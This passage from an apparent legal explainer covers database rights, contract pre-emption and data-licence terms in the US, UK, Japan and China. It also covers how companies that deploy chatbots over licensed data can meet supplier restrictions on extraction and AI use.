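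US copyright law also overrides, or pre-empts, some state laws, including some claims for breach of contract. It can override a contract claim because a contract that forbids copying can look like a private substitute for copyright, even for facts that Congress and the courts have left free to use.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company had spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into one database. A customer bought a consumer copy and put the listings online. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence that came with the product. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, which restricts everyone, because a contract affects only its parties.

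Other courts have been less willing to let companies use contracts and other state law to prevent copying. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim against Google by the lyrics site Genius, which had hidden a pattern of apostrophes in its lyrics to detect copying. The court held that suing over a broken promise not to copy the lyrics was too similar to suing for copyright infringement. In 2024, a California judge also found that copyright law overrode X's attempt to use state law to stop a company from collecting public posts.

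A US owner has a better chance if it can show that a subscriber broke a promise about something other than copying. For example, the subscriber might have agreed to pay a fee for each account and use only one. Opening 24 accounts to avoid the question limit would break that agreement even if the subscriber could legally copy the facts. The owner could also bring a trade secret claim if its collection qualifies as a trade secret.

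### The UK, Japan and China

The UK has kept its own version of the European right. Mondaq's *Opinion of the Advocate-General of the European Court of Justice* explains that the Copyright and Rights in Databases Regulations 1997 protect a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. If an employee makes the database at work, the employer normally owns the right.

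The UK and the EU stopped protecting each other's new databases on 1 January 2021. A new database made by a company established only in the UK gets the UK right but not the EU one. A database that had both rights before that date keeps them for the remaining term. UK courts generally follow European rulings from before that date, including *British Horseracing Board* and *Directmedia*. *CV-Online* came later and does not bind them, so an owner in the UK might not have to prove a risk to its investment in the same way.

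AI litigation has not yet clarified the UK database right. Getty Images included a database claim in its case against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, but dropped its claims about copying during training. The High Court's November 2025 ruling dealt instead with trade marks and another kind of copyright claim.

Japan and China protect some data through their laws on unfair competition, without requiring the owner to prove that it was secret or that collecting it took a substantial investment. Since 2019, Japan's law has covered "shared data with limited access". To qualify, a business must supply the data to selected customers, hold a significant amount of it electronically and control access electronically, for example with passwords. The law prohibits obtaining the data by improper means such as fraud. It also prohibits customers who received the data lawfully from misusing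 it for unfair gain in breach of a duty about how to manage it.

The pay-survey firm's database fits this description well. The drug publisher might have more difficulty, because the law makes an exception for data identical to information available to the public for free. A rival could rely on that exception if the entries only repeat official labels.

China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which took effect on 15 October 2025, added a rule on data. A business may not use fraud, coercion, circumvention of technical controls or other improper means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The rule applies only if the conduct harms that business and disrupts competition. Someone who uses false accounts to get around a limit on questions would be easier to pursue under this rule than a genuine subscriber who stays within the limit.

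### When the deployer licenses the data

Many deployers don't own all the data their chatbots use. A travel company might license flight information, and a recruitment service might buy salary data. Loading licensed records into a search index copies them to another medium, so the deployer needs permission for that copy as well as for the answers it gives users.

The terms in *Ryanair* show how narrow such permission can be. Ryanair banned commercial users from extracting data with automated software unless they had a written licence. The licence it offered gave access to prices, flights and timetables "for the sole purpose of price comparison". A deployer with that licence could build a chatbot that finds the cheapest flight to Dublin. If the chatbot also let users download a complete timetable to build their own product, the deployer would probably exceed the permitted purpose.

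Some terms have set a numerical limit on how much data a developer can pass on. Before Twitter became X, its developer policy let a developer give each user up to 50,000 posts or profiles a day, and only through non-automated means such as a spreadsheet download. To comply, a deployer would have to track each user's daily total across every feature of its product. Limiting the size of each reply wouldn't be enough if the user could ask for the next batch.

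Restrictions on AI use require different checks. In June 2025, X banned the use of its posts to train or fine-tune large general-purpose models. A deployer with posts in its chatbot's context would have to check whether the model's supplier could train on its customers' conversations, and keep the posts out of any training data of its own. A term that bans all AI processing would rule out the chatbot itself.

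An open licence can require a deployer to release data it wants to protect. OpenStreetMap releases its data under the Open Database License, which allows commercial use but limits how people can restrict access to the data. A deployer that adapts the database and uses the result publicly must offer the adapted database, or a file of its changes, under the same terms. If it distributes a copy with technical restrictions, it must also offer an unrestricted copy. A deployer that merges its own paid data into the map could therefore have to release the combined data, so it should check the licence first and keep the two collections separate where possible.

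A deployer also has to pass the supplier's restrictions on to its users, because the supplier usually has no contract with them. If the licence forbids bulk export, the deployer's terms should forbid it too, and the deployer should keep logs it can use to investigate a suspected breach. The supplier may also ask for a right to inspect those logs, and the deployer can make inspection easier by recording which supplier provided each chunk.

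A deployer that promises its supplier to "prevent" all extraction could be liable the first time a user succeeds, even if it used every defence available. It can more realistically promise to take agreed measures, such as a daily limit, an output filter and the closure of suspicious accounts. If the supplier has the EU database right and the data is available to the public, the licence can't require the deployer to forbid lawful users from taking insubstantial parts.
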